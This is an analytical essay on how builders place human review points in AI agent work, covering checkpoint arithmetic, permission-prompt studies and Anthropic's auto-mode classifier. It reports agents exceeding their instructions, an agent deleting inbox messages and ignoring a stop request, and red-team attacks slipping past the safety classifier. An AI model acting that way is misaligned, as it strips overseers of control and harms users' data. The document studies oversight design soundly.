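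A builder can keep most of the benefit by slowing people down only where the model is likely to be wrong. Suppose 1% of answers are wrong, and four-fifths of those errors are among the 5% of answers that the model marks as uncertain. About one in six of the marked answers is then wrong, and making users wait only on those marked answers takes around 16 minutes per error avoided. The delay is worthwhile when a mistake would mislead a treatment guideline, but not when it would only put the wrong ingredient on a shopping list. The builder has to know how reliable the model's confidence is and how much harm a mistake would do, and the harm depends more on the user's work than on the model.

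## Task structure, human review points and specialised data

An interface affects how well a person judges the model's work. A builder also decides how often she judges it, by adding review points where work stops until a person has checked or approved it. The builder can supply specialised data, which may improve the work or make it easier to check.

### What a check does to a chain of errors

Take again the agent that gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time, and so produces a sound result about 37% of the time. Suppose it is reviewing the vitamin D trials, and the harness stops after every ten steps so that the researcher can look over the work. About 9.6% of these ten-step blocks contain an error. If she catches a share d of the faulty blocks and fixes them, the chance of a sound review is

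[1 − 0.096 × (1 − d)]^10

This formula assumes she has one chance to catch each error. But a wrong dose in a table may stay visible, so she has another chance to catch it at each later check. The right-hand column below assumes that she is as likely to notice an old error as a new one. Most real work probably falls between the two columns.

| Share of faulty blocks she catches | Sound reviews with one chance per error | Sound reviews with a new chance at every check |
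|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37% | 37% |
| 14% | 42% | 66% |
| 50% | 61% | 91% |
| 90% | 91% | 99% |

With one chance per error, ten careless checks that catch 14% of faulty blocks add only five points.

Frequent checks also save work. If the reviewer catches every error and the agent redoes everything from the first mistake onwards, the agent wastes 37 steps on average with a single check at the end, and about five with a check every ten steps. Both figures cover only the first attempt, and the redone steps can fail too.

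Checks take time, however, and in *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) worked out where to put them. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on tasks such as planning a trip and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven disliked waiting until the end to confirm the result, but one said they would "rather do it myself" than check every step. When a result was wrong, people usually read the agent's history from the beginning until they found the first bad step, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest.

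Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a formula for the user's expected time, with separate terms for confirming a result, finding an error, explaining the correction and redoing the work. A program works backwards from the last step to find where the user should check the work to minimise that time. In one example, the agent gets the first two of five steps right 70% of the time and the other three 85% to 90% of the time. Once the user has confirmed the first step, it is best to check after steps 2, 3 and 5, so steps 4 and 5 run without a check between them.

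In a test with 48 people, this schedule cut task completion time by about 14% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of them preferred it. The agent was a simulation with errors fixed in advance. The formula also assumes that a person checking a result always recognises whether it is wrong, but in the first study, people failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 trials.

A simpler formula shows that efficient checks become less frequent as models improve. If a check takes c minutes, each step fails with probability q, and each wasted step costs s minutes, total time is lowest when checks are about √(2c/(qs)) steps apart. With a two-minute check, half a minute per wasted step and a 1% error rate, that means checking about every 28 steps. At a 0.1% error rate, it means checking about every 89 steps. A builder who uses review points only to save time would therefore remove about two-thirds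 of them whenever the error rate fell tenfold.

### Whether people keep checking

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines how much people supervise agents in real work, using millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in one product, Claude Code. Its API traffic came from thousands of customers, but it could study only single actions in that data because it can't reliably tell which requests belong to the same task. To protect privacy, Claude rather than staff classified the records.

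At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the setting. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions, while people with around 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks something or is stopped.

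Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee Claude, but have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. The interruptions fit this explanation but are weak evidence for it. In about 32% of them, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% they stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some interrupted because they already had the help they needed. The figures don't measure how closely users watched during the other 91% of turns. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted agents more from the start, or attempt harder work that needs more intervention.

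The longest turns also grew longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length exceeded by only one in a thousand turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, before declining somewhat. The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks better models weren't the only cause.

It calls the result a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Data from Anthropic's own staff partly support this. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic also mentions METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but accepts that it isn't comparable with the length of a run.

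If the overhang is real, habit, trust and default settings limit autonomy, and a product builder can influence all of them. But the same data suggest that people allow more autonomy as they gain experience, even without a better model. The study covers mainly programmers, who can test code before they use it. Anthropic notes that trust may grow more slowly in law, medicine or finance, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it.

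People still often intervene when coding agents work on long tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI's research staff had given these tasks to coding agents. An automatic classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with unclear outcomes. The figure doesn't show whether the agents would have succeeded without help, or how many of the interventions were more than a brief instruction.

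Supervisors also have less time for each agent. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Even if its staff had done nothing but supervise, they could have spent only about 20 minutes on each hour of agent work.

### Letting a program approve actions

Many users approve requests without reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent run without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. These categories overlap, and because people mostly report cases that went wrong, the counts don't show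 how often approval fails.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. The company replaced most prompts with an automatic check. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run without a check, as do edits inside the project folder. A classifier examines the rest in two passes. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and intentionally blocks too much, and the second reasons about the actions the first flagged.

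The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system prompts the user.

In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, a user's request to clean up a proposed change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic wrote that someone who approves every action carefully would arguably be worse off with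 auto mode.

Few people seem to review permission prompts carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on code in a test environment. Partway through, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

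Adding human review to the classifier would hardly have helped. People stopped only six commands that the classifier allowed, so the two together would have caught 943 of the 1,053, against 937 for the classifier alone. This is strong evidence against routine approval by someone who is busy with something else. It is weaker evidence about people working on their own projects, since the testers had nothing of their own to lose. The company also had an interest in the result, because its agents are more useful when they can run for longer.

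In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its personal and team plans. In October it announced the same change for most Claude apps on those plans, although the tests it had published there covered only Claude Code.

People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), an experiment with 113 participants who didn't work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's requests, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. The experiment compared three designs.

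| Design | Share of excess actions stopped | Average number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 60% | 18 |
| A model approves some actions and passes on the rest | 54% | 10 |
| User sets rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 40% | 10.9 |

Yan's participants had only 18 decisions to make, read plain descriptions instead of commands, and saw an excess action in more than a third of cases. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones. These differences probably explain much of the gap, though many of the actions Yan used were also mild. For example, 88% of the people who approved every action let the assistant phone the airport unasked.

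When the model made the first decision, it passed all seven excess actions to the user, who approved 46% of them. These actions went ahead because users approved them, although some participants may have welcomed the extra help. The rules did even worse because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left the decision to them. They then approved two-thirds of the excess actions they were asked about. Participants felt about equally in control with all three designs. Yan tested people online with nothing at stake, and people may be more careful with their own money and messages.

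Permission prompts are a poor way to keep people in charge, because a program can often judge whether a command is dangerous. Replacing the prompt with a program also reduces the work of supervising the agent. By contrast, when a literature-review assistant asks the researcher which trials to trust, it needs her judgement to decide what the review should say.

But the assistant's accept button can lead to the same problem. If she has to accept 200 claims, she may be clicking without reading by the fiftieth, and the assistant then works much like an agent even though its design hasn't changed. A builder could ask for fewer and larger decisions, such as whether to include each trial, and have her decide before she sees the model's answer, as in the cognitive forcing experiments. The builder could also occasionally insert known errors, as in Anthropic's test, and measure how many of them users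 catch. This would give the company a measured value for d in the formula, which it would otherwise have to guess.

### Where to ask for a person's judgement

The table compares four of the ways builders can put human judgement into an agent's work, for a run of 500 actions. It uses Anthropic's estimate that about 0.8% of actions on its API can't be undone.

| Design | Requests in a run of 500 actions | What the person decides | What she can easily miss |
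|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 500 | Whether each step may go ahead | A dangerous step among routine ones |
| Approve the plan | 1 or a few | Whether the approach makes sense | Mistakes in carrying out the plan |
| Approve only what can't be undone | About 4 | Whether to send, pay or delete | Errors of judgement in reversible work |
| Interrupt at will | None | When to step in | Anything that happens while she isn't watching |

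Approving every action requires far more attention than people have. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with two safeguards for the same agent, one that sends its reviewer five questions a day and one that sends five hundred. After hundreds of harmless actions, the second reviewer may approve a malicious one without reading it, even though the second safeguard seems safer. The example is hypothetical, but the fall in the testers' catch rate over a session supports it.

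*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the action under review may not contain the information that even a careful reviewer needs. An agent might ask to read a patient list, and an hour later ask to email a file to a supplier. Each request could be reasonable alone, but together they could leak medical records. Showing reviewers the recent history along with each request would help, but they would have more to read.

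People look at plans more critically than at permission requests. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of permission requests. A plan is short, comes before the work starts, and is about what the user wants, which she knows better than the model does. But a high rejection rate doesn't prove that people reject the right plans. Some rejections may be matters of taste, and nobody has shown how often people approve bad plans. A researcher could also approve a sensible plan for the vitamin D review and still get a report with wrong doses.

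If people approve only irreversible actions, they get few enough requests to read them all. This suits harm that comes from a particular action, such as deleting a database. In a literature review, leaving out an important trial is easy to reverse, so it wouldn't need approval, but it may mislead anyone who reads the finished report. The builder also needs a reliable way to recognise irreversible actions. Yan tested a model that sorted tools by what they can do, and when a simulated user forbade a category, 14% of the tools in that category got through. The model judged each tool from its description, without looking at what a particular request would do. Anthropic's 0.8% figure is also an estimate by Claude, and it would be higher for an agent that answers customers all day.

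In the experiments with Collaborative Gym, most professionals preferred being able to interrupt the agent at any time to taking turns with it. But this leaves the user to decide when to step in, and six of the eight people in Zhou and colleagues' first study said they were still unsure when to check, even though they could take control. Users who look away can miss the moment when stepping in would have helped, but they save little time if they have to watch constantly.

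For a review point to be safe, the harness also has to block the next action, rather than relying on the model to follow an instruction to wait. Yan cites a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

Agents can also ask for help. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code paused for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason, in 35% of pauses, was to offer a choice between approaches. These pauses let users make the choices they care about, but only if the model can tell which those are. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may pause at the wrong moments.

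A builder can combine these designs, for example by having a person approve the plan and anything irreversible while a program checks the rest. That would use the person's attention better than 500 prompts. But the product would still be an agent, at about level 4 on the Feng scale, and it would be easier to delegate to. Review points favour assistants only when the person makes decisions that shape the result. Reviews may also lapse under a heavy workload, as happened at the software company He and colleagues studied, where people reviewed a smaller share of changes as the number of changes grew.

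There is little evidence on why people approve the agent requests they do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found no earlier study of how developers decide on individual requests from coding agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that researchers know little about whether developers who review an agent's code carefully also look closely at its actions. A company that relies on careful code reviewers to catch dangerous commands is therefore making an untested assumption.

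### Data that help people and agents alike

A builder can also invest in specialised data, meaning material about one field that a general model handles badly or has never received. Most specialised data helps assistants and agents equally. If a company buys access to the full text of 50,000 clinical trials, its literature-review assistant and its research agent can both search them. Task environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can practise and software can score the result, help agents more, because a developer can use them to train a model to finish jobs alone, while a person has little use for them.

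Other data seem to favour people, because their value lies in helping someone check or decide. But agents can usually benefit from them too.

The simplest example is the literature-review assistant's links between claims and passages. They help the researcher check the claims, but an agent's harness can also have a second model compare every claim with its passage, without getting tired. The researcher keeps an advantage when a passage is accurate but misleading, for instance because the trial recruited only people who already had enough vitamin D. She may know that this matters even if the passage doesn't mention it.

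Records of past expert decisions might include every trial that a team of reviewers excluded over ten years, with the reasons. When the assistant shows similar past cases beside a new trial, the researcher can see where she is departing from the team's usual practice and decide whether she should. But an agent can also use such records. Anthropic did something similar when it tested its classifier, which now makes most decisions about whether to allow an action. Some of the 52 excessive actions in the test set came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action.

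With a list of known failures, a checker knows where to look. If a company finds that its model often confuses weekly and daily doses, its assistant can highlight doses and show the original units beside them. In the 100-step example, raising the share of errors the researcher catches from 14% to 50% would raise the share of sound reviews from 42% to 61%, assuming she has one chance to catch each error. A new model with half the error rate would raise it to about 65% with no improvement in her checking. For a job like this, a good list of failures could therefore help almost as much as halving the model's errors, and the company doesn't have to wait for a provider to release a better model. These figures are illustrative, and the same arithmetic applies if the checker isn't a person.

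### Whether data outlast software built around a model

Forethought prefers good datasets to scaffolding written for one model because it expects datasets to depend on a broader and more stable way of building AI. It argues this without measurements. The studies of agent harnesses give some support to the idea that scaffolding loses value, but they didn't test how quickly datasets lose it.

Datasets probably differ in how long they stay useful. A passage from a published trial stays useful as long as people rely on the trial, and expert decisions stay useful until the standards of the field change. A list of one model's typical mistakes may go out of date when the next model makes different ones, so it has much the same weakness as scaffolding. A builder would have to repeat the tests with each new model, but could reuse the questions.

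Forethought also suggests investing in work that will be slow to automate, such as work that needs human input or biological experiments. For example, a drug company could record a specialist's forecast of how many patients will join a trial and compare it with the number who had joined two years later. No competitor can produce such a record quickly, however good its model is. Developers could use the record to help managers judge trial designs by showing them which past forecasts were too optimistic, and also to train an agent to make the forecasts.

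Much of this advice is about making automation easier. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt tell people who work on important problems to document good examples of their work, use standard templates and choose tasks with clear inputs and outputs, so that AI can take over more of them. This could speed up a useful application considerably, but it would often speed up agents at least as much as assistants. The benchmarks they suggest could favour either kind of product. A benchmark that scored finished reviews would help developers train agents to write them, while one that scored what people decide after using a tool would reward assistance.

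Measurements from real products are harder to interpret. Thomson Reuters' data improved the model itself, which could serve assistants or autonomous agents, and the Turkish school experiment didn't separate the effect of the teachers' material from the effect of the rule about hints.

A clearer result comes from Anthropic's auto mode, in which a classifier instead of a person checks the agent's actions. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tried to get harmful actions past the classifier. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public and whether it held unsaved changes, and added rules on handling confidential data. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never received, it caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The attacks were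 artificial, and Anthropic changed several things at once. Still, specialised information improved oversight, which made it easier to let an agent run alone.

A person approving the same action would also benefit from knowing that the repository is public. To find out whether a person or a classifier benefits more, a builder could give both the same information, have each work with the same model, and compare how many more errors each catches. The result might differ between a code repository, where a few facts settle whether an action is safe, and a clinical trial, where the researcher has to decide what the facts mean for her review.

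A company that wants its records of expert decisions to help people more than autonomous agents can limit who receives them. It can show past decisions to its own users, refuse to sell them as training data, and require the provider of the underlying model not to train on them. This protects the advantage only as long as the company keeps its policy. A company with thousands of recorded expert decisions could use them to build an agent itself, and Elicit started with an assistant and added an agent later.
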